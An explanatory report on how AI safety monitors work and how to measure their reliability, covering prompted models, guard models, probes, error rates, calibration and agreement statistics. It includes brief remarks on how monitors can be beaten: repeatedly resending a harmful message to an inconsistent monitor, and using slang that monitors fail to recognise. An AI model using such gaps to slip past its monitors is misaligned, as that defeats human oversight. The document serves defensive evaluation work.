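# Prompted general-purpose models as safety classifiers: reliability and calibration compared with purpose-trained classifiers

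## How prompted monitors and purpose-trained classifiers work

A safety monitor is a program that reads a message to an AI system, the system's answer, or an action an AI agent is about to take, and decides whether to flag it. Depending on the set-up, a flag blocks the answer, sends the case to a person, or only adds an entry to a log. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, also train the models to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's work on monitors, argues that current training does not make those refusals robust enough, which is why companies use a separate monitor as well.

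A prompted monitor is a general-purpose language model that judges each item using an operator's written instructions about what counts as harmful, with no training specific to the task. A purpose-trained classifier is a model trained on examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless. This approach is older, and services such as the Perspective API used it to score online comments for toxicity before chatbots were common. Prompted monitors are much easier to set up, but whether they are as dependable is harder to say, partly because "dependable" can mean several things.

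### One message, four monitors

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant tells them to steal one from the zoo. The question is harmless but the answer is not, so a monitor's input must specify which of the two to judge.

For a prompted monitor, software places the exchange below a set of instructions, sends the combined text to a language model and searches the reply for a verdict. The instructions specify what to flag, such as answers that encourage crime. Kramár and colleagues define such a classifier as a pair of one prompt and one model. The operator needs a written policy and access to a capable model, and can change the policy by editing the text. However, running a second model of similar ability over every interaction can double the cost.

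Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a guard model, a purpose-trained classifier that developers make by fine-tuning (further training) an existing language model. Its input is much like the prompted monitor's, with a list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. For the tiger question, Llama Guard returns "safe". For the answer, it returns "unsafe", with a second line giving the code for criminal planning. Unlike the prompted monitor, Llama Guard was trained specifically for this task. Meta's red team (staff who probe models for failures) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the developers trained a small Llama 2 model on three quarters of them. When Inan and colleagues tested the same Llama 2 model without this training, it produced only malformed output.

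OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a policy-trained reasoner, a language model trained to apply whatever written policy it receives. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one setup, in which the policy goes in the system message, the slot for standing instructions, and a short added instruction makes the reply end in VIOLATION or SAFE. Given the tiger answer and a policy against encouraging theft, the model writes out its reasoning about the relevant clause and then its verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded judgments that matched those of human experts. Training therefore required expert labels, but a developer who deploys the model needs only a written policy and can change it by editing the text. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained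 on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Safety reasoning also took up to 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches.

An activation probe does not read the text at all. As the monitored model processes the tiger exchange, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers from one layer. In the simplest version it computes

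score = σ( b + (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ )

where xⱼ is the activation vector for token j, n is the number of tokens, w and b are weights fitted to labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score passes a set cut-off, the probe flags the exchange. Averaging has an obvious weakness, because one harmful sentence in a long document barely moves the mean, and Kramár and colleagues tested designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead.

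Because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes use about a million times less computation than language-model monitors. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers who use the model only through a company's interface do not normally have. A probe also cannot take a written policy as input, so to change what it flags, the operator has to relabel examples and refit it. This may not require many examples. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe that they had trained on synthetic data by adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would run. Replacing the monitored model also normally means collecting prompts, extracting activations and refitting the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from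 Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) investigates ways to avoid this work.

### Where the kinds overlap

Some purpose-trained classifiers can also be partly adapted through their prompts. A traditional classifier learns a policy only from labelled examples, so it needs retraining when the policy changes. Llama Guard also has the policy in its prompt. To make the model follow that policy, its developers randomly deleted some categories from the instructions during training, and changed an example's label to "safe" if every category it violated had been deleted. Inan and colleagues tested the model on OpenAI's moderation data, measuring how well it separated harmful from harmless items, with 1 as a perfect score. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and a few examples for each of OpenAI's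 categories. OpenAI's own classifier, which was trained for this kind of data, scored 0.856.

Some guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, now reason before they decide. *RealGuard* (2026) presents one that compresses its reasoning enough to make routine decisions in 27 to 57 milliseconds, at least twelve times faster than an earlier reasoning guard.

Developers also use prompted models to build purpose-trained classifiers. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained the guard model in *WildGuard* on about 87,000 items and used GPT-4 with written instructions to check many of the labels. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the majority of human annotators on 92% of items for harmful prompts but only 82% for harmful responses. A classifier trained on such labels presumably learns some of the prompted model's mistakes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) instead generates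 synthetic training data from a "constitution", a written document of permitted and forbidden content. This policy is as readable as a prompt, but an edit takes effect only after a new round of data generation and training.

Operators also combine different kinds of monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that uses both trained classifiers and activation probes, and runs the checks that need more compute only on content that a less compute-intensive stage has flagged.

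### How a verdict becomes a score

A bare "safe" or "unsafe" gives the operator nothing to adjust and no way to pick out the doubtful cases. Probes produce a number directly. For language models, researchers usually recover one from the probabilities of the answer tokens. Before a model writes its next token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including ones that are no answer at all. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the two that matter and rescale them to sum to one:

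P(unsafe) = p("unsafe") / ( p("unsafe") + p("safe") )

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.20 and everything else the remaining 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

The same arithmetic works for a prompted monitor. Hu's (2026) benchmark *Safety-Flag* runs general-purpose models and guard models on the same items. The general-purpose models choose between A (flag) and B (do not flag), and Hu rescales the probabilities of those two letters. McKenzie and colleagues found that prompted models often refused to engage with the material, so they wrote two continuations, one for each verdict, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

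As an alternative to token probabilities, Hu also asks each model to state its confidence from 1 to 10 and rescales the answer to run from 0 to 1. This stated confidence is coarser, and it need not match the token probabilities because the model generates it as text.

Operators often can't use token probabilities, because some reasoning models' interfaces don't provide them. Hu could record only a verdict and a stated confidence for gpt-5.4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, developers can request log-probabilities, the form in which the interface reports token probabilities, only with reasoning turned off, and requesting them from older models such as gpt-5 returns an error. The restriction remains in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Developers can still turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so a monitor built on either of the latter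 two has no token probabilities. The scoring method used in much of the research is therefore unavailable for the strongest model in OpenAI's current range.

Even when the probabilities are visible, reasoning before the verdict changes what they mean. A model that has just written an argument that a message is harmful will tend to put nearly all its probability on "unsafe". The score then reflects confidence given that argument, and another run might have produced a different argument.

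### Errors, thresholds and rare harms

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful items it fails to flag. The monitor flags items that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also causes more false alarms.

A reviewer cannot work out from the false-alarm rate and miss rate alone how many flags are worth reading. That depends on precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. Suppose a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10% reads 100,000 items, of which 1% are harmful.

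| | Harmful (1,000) | Harmless (99,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 |
| Passed | 100 | 94,050 |

The monitor catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful items. It also raises 4,950 false alarms, so precision is 900 / 5,850, or about 15%, and a reviewer opens more than six flagged items, on average, for each harmful one. Halving the miss rate would increase precision only to 16%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would increase it to 48%.

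A false-alarm rate of 5% is not pessimistic, at least on test sets. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, introduces two guard models and compares them with four public ones. Of the public models, Llama Guard 4 had the lowest false-alarm rate, 6.8%, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items. Rates on ordinary traffic may well be lower, because benchmarks tend to include harmless items that look harmful.

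Many papers report F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of harmful items caught, or one minus the miss rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on prevalence because precision does. The monitor in the example has an F1 of 0.26. On a test set that is half harmful, the same monitor with the same two error rates would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. Test sets are often balanced in this way because a model that flagged everything would look perfect on a set with only harmful items, as Hu points out. But an F1 from a balanced set is a poor guide to how many false alarms a reviewer will see when harmful items are rare.

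Plain accuracy is worse still. The example monitor is right on 95% of items, and a monitor that flagged nothing would be right on 99%. What separates them is how much a miss matters, and Hu writes the trade-off as a cost:

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the prevalence and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example, the monitor is better than no monitor only if λ is above 5.5, because it raises 5.5 false alarms for every harmful item it catches. Almost anyone would accept that many false alarms to catch help with building a weapon, but they might not accept them to catch mild rudeness in a chat forum.

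### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

A monitor's consistency is separate from its correctness. A consistent monitor returns the same verdict on the same item when run again, and ideally also when its instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. Researchers who study human raters have long measured this kind of agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which correct for chance agreement.

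A monitor can be consistently wrong. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and the error rates of the models tested hardly changed from one random seed to the next. Inconsistency creates a separate problem, because users can resend a harmful message until the monitor misses it. If a monitor missed a random 10% of harmful messages on each run, a user who sent the same one ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Resending would not help if the monitor always missed the same messages.

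A monitor is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error measures the typical gap between the two. Operators who want to send doubtful cases to human reviewers rely on these figures, but a bad monitor can still score well on them. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. If 1% of messages were harmful, a program that passed every message with 99% confidence would be perfectly consistent and calibrated while catching none of the harmful ones.

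## Measuring agreement between raters

Safety monitors sort items into categories, as doctors do when they diagnose patients and researchers do when they code newspaper articles. Statisticians have worked since the 1950s on measuring how consistently human raters do this, and people who evaluate monitors now use the same statistics. The most obvious one, the percentage of items on which two raters agree, is misleading when harmful items are rare. Two monitors that each flag a random 1% of messages will agree on about 98% of them, nearly always because neither flagged the message.

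### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for chance agreement. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, give the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree. pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each kept flagging at the same rate but their choices on individual items were unrelated. With two labels,

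pₑ = (A's flag rate × B's flag rate) + (A's pass rate × B's pass rate)

Kappa is therefore the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieve. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative if the raters agree less often than expected by chance. For the two random monitors, pₒ and pₑ are both about 0.98, so kappa is 0.

### More raters, missing labels and ordered scales

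Cohen's kappa works only for two raters, but in 1971 the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a version for any number. For each item, Fleiss's version calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. If three of four labelers flag a message, three of the six pairs agree, so the item scores 0.5. The average over all items is the observed agreement, pₒ. For pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, it pools all the raters' labels, squares each category's share of the total and adds the squares.

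Because of this pooling, Fleiss's kappa for two raters does not equal Cohen's. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) points out that Fleiss had generalized an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and called it kappa.

Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's version differ when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose two monitors read 1,000 messages. Both flag 100, neither flags 700, and they disagree on 200. If each monitor alone flagged half of the disputed 200, Cohen's kappa is 0.38. If the stricter monitor flagged all 200, it is 0.41, even though the monitors agree no more often and now differ systematically. Fleiss's version gives 0.38 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff object to Cohen's kappa partly for this reason. The effect is small here, but a one-sided split is useful to know about because an operator may be able to fix it by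 moving a threshold.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreements:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four. Of their 20 labels, 14 are zeros and six are ones, so

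α = 1 − (20 − 1) × 4 / (14 × 6) = 0.095

They agree on 60% of items, which is barely better than chance.

Alpha also works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with ordered scales, where small disagreements count less than large ones. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers sort 12 items into five categories and leave out seven of the 48 possible labels. Alpha is 0.74 if the categories are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers, because most disagreements are between neighboring categories. This weighting is useful for a monitor that rates severity from 1 to 5. For flag-or-pass decisions by two raters on a large sample, alpha is nearly equal to Scott's pi.

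### The Landis and Koch labels

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81–1.00 |
| Substantial | 0.61–0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41–0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21–0.40 |
| Slight | 0.00–0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0.00 |

Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They wanted benchmarks for discussing a single example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patient records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The two agreed on 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients. Kappa was 0.208, which falls between the ranges for "slight" and "fair" agreement.

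The labels also do not reflect the consequences of disagreement. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York statistics text, says that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. A kappa of 0.6 might be acceptable for a monitor that only adds entries to a log, but not for one that closes accounts. Showing that kappa is significantly above zero does not help much either. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers should compare their agreement with perfect agreement and ask whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable.

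### The prevalence paradox

Kappa has a more serious problem with rare events. Suppose two raters label the same 1,000 items. In one case, each flags ten items, and they have five in common. In the other, each flags 500, and they have 495 in common.

| | Rare flags | Common flags |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 5 | 495 |
| Only A flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only B flags | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 985 | 495 |
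| Agreement (pₒ) | 99% | 99% |
| Chance agreement (pₑ) | 98.02% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 95% interval for kappa | 0.22–0.77 | 0.97–0.99 |

The raters disagree on ten items in both cases, yet kappa is "moderate" in one and "almost perfect" in the other. In the case with rare flags, the agreement expected by chance is 98.02%, so the raters can exceed it by less than two percentage points, and they achieve about half of that. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* credits Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) with describing this behavior in two-by-two tables.

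The intervals use the variance formula of Fleiss and colleagues, who found that earlier formulas, including Cohen's own, were wrong and usually made the intervals too wide. Even with the corrected formula, the interval for rare flags runs from "fair" to "substantial", because kappa depends almost entirely on the 15 items out of a thousand that received any flag.

### Whether to replace kappa

The statistician Kilem Gwet regards the paradox as a defect in how kappa estimates chance agreement. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters agree on 94% of 125 people, but Scott's pi is slightly below zero. Gwet's alternative coefficient, AC1, is 0.94 on the same data.

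AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different pₑ. Gwet assumes that raters guess on only some items, and that when at least one of them guesses, they agree half the time. The share of items that involve guessing is not observable, so Gwet approximates it by 4q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two flag rates. Multiplying by one half gives

pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

For the rare flags in the table, q is 0.01 and pₑ is 0.0198, so AC1 = (0.99 − 0.0198) / (1 − 0.0198) = 0.99. For the common flags, AC1 is 0.98, the same as kappa.

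The best argument for AC1 is that kappa can change a great deal with prevalence even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two monitors each judge 95% of harmful items and 95% of harmless items correctly, and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of items at any prevalence. By Gwet's formulas, their kappa falls from 0.81 when half the items are harmful to 0.14 when 1% are, while their AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89. A team that measured kappa on a balanced test set and then on live traffic, where harmful items are rare, might wrongly conclude that its monitors had deteriorated.

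However, the low kappa reflects a real inconsistency between the monitors. At 1% prevalence, when one of them flags an item, the other flags it only about 19% of the time. This would be obvious to someone reading the flags, but not from an AC1 of 0.89.

AC1 also fails Hayes and Krippendorff's test that a reliability coefficient of zero should mean the labels bear no statistical relationship to the items. The two monitors that flag a random 1% of messages have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.98. At that flag rate, AC1 rises only from 0.98 to 1 between random labeling and perfect agreement. This happens because AC1's estimate of chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5, even when some raters label completely at random, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes. AC1's assumption about guessing is also doubtful for monitors. A monitor that cannot tell whether a message is harmful may well pass it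 by default, and two monitors with the same default would agree far more than half the time.

AC1 values are also easy to misread. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that they are not comparable with kappas and that the Landis and Koch labels do not apply to them. Kappa seems the better default for rare harms, provided that nobody compares kappas from samples with different prevalence. Evaluators can report a simpler figure alongside it, the share of one rater's flagged items that the other rater also flags. In the table, this share is 50% for the rare flags and 99% for the common ones.

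### Agreement is not accuracy

Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Stability is a rater's agreement with itself when it labels the same items again. It can be poor because the rater is inconsistent from day to day, or because its criteria shift over months, which researchers call rater drift. Reproducibility is agreement between raters who work separately from the same instructions. Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard. An accurate monitor may still lack validity, since it could match a company's written policy exactly while the policy failed to capture what is harmful.

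A judge can be highly stable and still inaccurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) studied 21 LLM judges, language models prompted to choose the better of two answers. They repeated the comparisons and also swapped the order of the answers. Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest stability of the judges tested for stability, 0.992 out of 1. But it also had the strongest position bias. Answers in one position won about 69% of the time, when swapping should have made it 50%. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers, its kappa with the correct labels was only 0.29. Rerunning the judge on the same comparisons would not reveal position bias, because the bias affects each run in the same way.

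Two raters who share a bias can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and that two monitors both flag every message that mentions a gun and nothing else. They flag the same 60 messages, 50 of which are harmless questions about hunting or films. Their kappa is 1, even though they both miss the ten harmful messages that don't mention a gun. Human labelers who follow the same badly written guideline can produce the same result. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy when one rater has learned from the other, as WildGuard did from labels that GPT-4 had checked.

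Disagreement between two monitors is more informative about their errors than agreement is. When they give opposite verdicts on an item, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of items, their error rates add up to at least 10%. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on their errors, because both can be wrong about the same item.

### Shared errors in panels

An operator might try to cancel out mistakes by running several monitors and taking a majority vote. This works well if the mistakes are independent. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful messages independently, the majority misses only 2.8%. But suppose 5% of harmful messages use slang that none of the monitors recognizes, and only the remaining misses are independent. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, but the majority now misses 5.8%, because no voting rule can recover the messages that all three miss.

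Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect for nine language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

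n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges (k = 9) whose errors have a correlation of φ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

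Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable. That probably isn't the main explanation, because the panel had only about 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where each pair of answers has a fixed correct choice.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a test closer to safety monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, which made the three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, while the individual models averaged 71%. A majority of three does worse than its average member when there are more items that exactly two members get wrong than items that only one gets wrong. With 300 pairs, the three-point difference could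 be noise, but the results show no sign that voting helped.

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies makes their errors less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its panel beat every individual judge, though it had only about 2.6 effective votes. In Kohli's main test, models from the same family were barely more correlated than others, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another.

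Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation more. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, the panel had 3.1 effective votes on the safety pairs. It was right on 71% of them, which only matched the average accuracy of GPT, Claude and Grok judging alone. These panels consisted of general-purpose models, so the results do not show whether a purpose-trained classifier's errors would be more independent.

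### What to report for a monitor

The full two-by-two table of the monitor's verdicts against trusted labels is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every other figure from it. Monitors with similar kappas can behave very differently. In the table below, Monitor A is the example monitor from the previous section, and Monitor B is a hypothetical one that reads the same 100,000 items.

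| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 900 | 150 |
| Harmful, passed | 100 | 850 |
| Harmless, flagged | 4,950 | 50 |
| Harmless, passed | 94,050 | 98,950 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.05% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Monitor A catches most of the harm but sends its reviewers a large number of false alarms, while Monitor B rarely alerts them and misses most of the harm. An operator needs both error rates and the prevalence of harm to choose between them. Monitor A's kappa would be 0.85 with the same error rates on a test set that was half harmful.

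A report of kappa should also include a confidence interval that treats each item as one observation, however many models voted on it. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs, with ten judges voting on each pair, and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In up to 28% of samples, the result was significant only if they counted all 1,000 votes as independent.

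Finally, kappa and raw agreement should come from the same items. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% raw agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, had a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. But MT-Bench has three possible labels (A wins, B wins, tie), and correcting 85% for a chance rate of one third gives a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the 85% figure excludes comparisons that people called ties.

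## Agreement studies: human labellers and prompted models

A monitor's measured error rates depend on the labels used to evaluate it. Those labels usually come from people, who often disagree about what is harmful.

### How far people agree on harm

Some public safety datasets come with a kappa. Rao and colleagues report one for each of the three questions that crowdworkers answered about WildGuard's test set, and *BingoGuard* (2025) reports one for labels of harm severity. Other datasets come only with percentage agreement, including the chatbot messages in *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the question-and-answer pairs in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and the conversations in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024). For these three, the kappas below are estimates based on the percentage agreement and how common each label is.

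| Dataset and question | Labelers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard: is the request harmful? | 3 per item | – | 0.55 |
| WildGuard: is the answer harmful? | 3 per item | – | 0.50 |
| WildGuard: is the answer a refusal? | 3 per item | – | 0.72 |
| BingoGuard: how severe is the harm? | At least 3 per item | – | 0.53 |
| BeaverTails: is the exchange safe? | 3.3 per item on average | 81.7% | About 0.63 |
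| ToxicChat: is the message toxic? | 4 researchers | 96.1% | 0.71–0.85 |
| Aegis: is the conversation safe? | At least 3 per item | About 74% | 0.45–0.68 |

Much of the gap between ToxicChat's 96% agreement and BeaverTails' 82% is due to chance. Only 7% of the ToxicChat trial messages were toxic, so labellers would have agreed on about 87% of them by chance, compared with 51% in BeaverTails. Where ToxicChat falls in its range depends on whether the 96% is the average agreement between pairs of researchers or the share of messages on which all four agreed. For Aegis, it depends on whether labellers had to agree only on "safe" or "not safe", or on one of 15 labels.

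WildGuard's crowdworkers read the same exchanges for all three questions, yet they agreed much more about refusals than about harm. Harm may be harder to judge, or people may judge it by different standards. Either explanation is likelier than carelessness, which would probably have lowered agreement about refusals too.

### Carelessness, opinion and policy

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google (2023) studied these differences by having 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, for example because they had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed a great deal, so carelessness was probably not the main cause.

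In-house safety experts also labeled the conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Individual mistakes largely cancel out in a majority vote of 104 people, so a gap this one-sided must come from different standards. Either the experts were stricter, or they recognized harms that the crowd did not. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary traffic, because these conversations were designed to be provocative.

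Differences between groups of raters are harder to quantify. Latine raters agreed among themselves most on a standard measure of reliability, but white raters were the most consistent on two other measures. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences of belief from rater error.

Differences in policy are easier to identify. Suppose a user asks how to steal from a shop and the assistant refuses. WildGuard's labellers would mark the request as harmful and the answer as harmless. BeaverTails has one label for the whole exchange, which would be "safe" because the refusal removes the risk. Aegis also has one label per conversation, but its labellers could choose "unsafe" because of the request alone. Each dataset's labels are correct under its own rules. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on a monitor that adapts to different policies, checked a sample of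 BeaverTails labels against another policy and attributed most of the changed verdicts to such mismatches.

A classifier can be much less accurate when its training labels describe something other than the text it has to judge. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model using labels for whole conversations as if they were labels for the answers. Its F1 on the answers in WildGuard's test set was 0.51, compared with 0.75 when the training labels described the answers.

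Some items remain ambiguous even under a single policy. Aegis labellers could mark these "Needs Caution", and 148 of the 1,199 test items carry that label. In the 2024 paper, Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard, one that counted such items as unsafe and one that counted them as safe. Both versions separated harmful from harmless items equally well on the Aegis test set, scoring 0.941 out of 1. But which version had the higher F1 depended on the test set. The stricter version scored higher on Aegis (0.85 against 0.76) and lower on OpenAI's moderation data (0.68 against 0.77).

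### The ceiling that noisy labels set

Most datasets keep only the majority label. A conversation that 51 of 104 raters consider unsafe then gets the same label as one that none of them do. With few raters, the label also depends partly on who is chosen. If 40% of people would call a message harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen labellers will call it harmful about 35% of the time.

Wrong labels limit how well any monitor can score. If a monitor's true accuracy is a, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent, then

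measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a labeler is wrong at rate e, a perfect monitor (a = 1) scores only 1 − e against that labeler. In BeaverTails, two labelers disagree on about 18% of items, as expected if each were independently wrong about 10% of the time. A perfect monitor would then score about 90% against a single labeler, and the smaller release of BeaverTails has just one labeler per item. Against a majority of three, it would score about 97%, though this figure is optimistic because some items mislead several labelers at once. Where labelers disagree about policy, true accuracy is undefined until someone chooses the policy.

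Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between monitors. If 10% of labels are wrong, monitors that are really 95% and 90% accurate would score 86% and 82%. Noise distorts the results most when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and labelers catch them all but also wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. They would label 1,990 messages harmful. A perfect monitor would flag only 1,000 of these, so it would appear to miss about half of the harmful messages.

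A purpose-trained classifier can exceed this ceiling if it learns from the same labelers, because it learns their habits and mistakes. Rao and colleagues compared a prompted GPT-4 with BeaverDam, a guard model trained on BeaverTails. BeaverDam had the higher F1 on BeaverTails' own test set (0.90 against 0.83), but GPT-4 had the higher F1 on the answers in WildGuard's test set (0.77 against 0.63). A classifier's lead on the test set of the dataset it was trained on is therefore weak evidence that it is better at recognizing harm.

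### Guard models that learned from other models

Some guard models were trained on labels from a general-purpose model, which makes the comparison between prompted monitors and purpose-trained classifiers less clear. The table covers guard models from 2023 to early 2025.

| Guard model | Main sources of training labels |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta's red team |
| BeaverDam | Crowdworkers |
| Aegis-Guard (2024) | Human annotators |
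| HarmBench classifiers | GPT-4 |
| WildGuard | GPT-4, OpenAI's moderation classifier and older human-written datasets |
| Llama 3.1 AegisGuard (2025) | Human annotators for requests; human annotators and three prompted models for answers |

GPT-4's judgments indirectly helped shape the 2025 AegisGuard, although its developers did not use GPT-4 to label anything. When people had voted a whole conversation unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues used three open models to label whether the answer itself was harmful. They chose the models and prompts whose labels correlated best with those of WildGuard, which was trained largely on GPT-4's judgments.

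How closely a trained classifier reproduces GPT-4's judgments probably depends on the items it was trained on. WildGuard came close to GPT-4 on its own test set, with an F1 of 0.75 against 0.77 for answers and 0.89 against 0.88 for requests. A HarmBench classifier trained to copy GPT-4 matched it on HarmBench's answers (0.87 against 0.86) but fell far behind on WildGuard's (0.60 against 0.77). Showing that two classifiers make the same mistakes would require comparing their errors item by item, because classifiers with similar F1 scores can make different errors.

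GPT-4 also affected some of the test labels. Rao and colleagues re-read the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority, and Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages that their labelers had missed. These checks surely removed some errors, but they would have missed any labeler's mistake that GPT-4 shared. This gives GPT-4, and perhaps the classifiers trained on its output, an advantage on those test sets.

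### Prompted models as extra raters

Another way to assess prompted models is to treat them as additional raters and measure their agreement with people. Health researchers often do this. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used a language model as a judge. In the studies that compared the model with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks.

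Many checks of how well models agree with human annotators use small samples. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with two human annotators on 50 answers and chose the model that agreed with them best, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.61. These kappas are probably slightly too high, because the study used the same 50 answers to choose the model and to measure its agreement.

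#### Answers to users with psychosis

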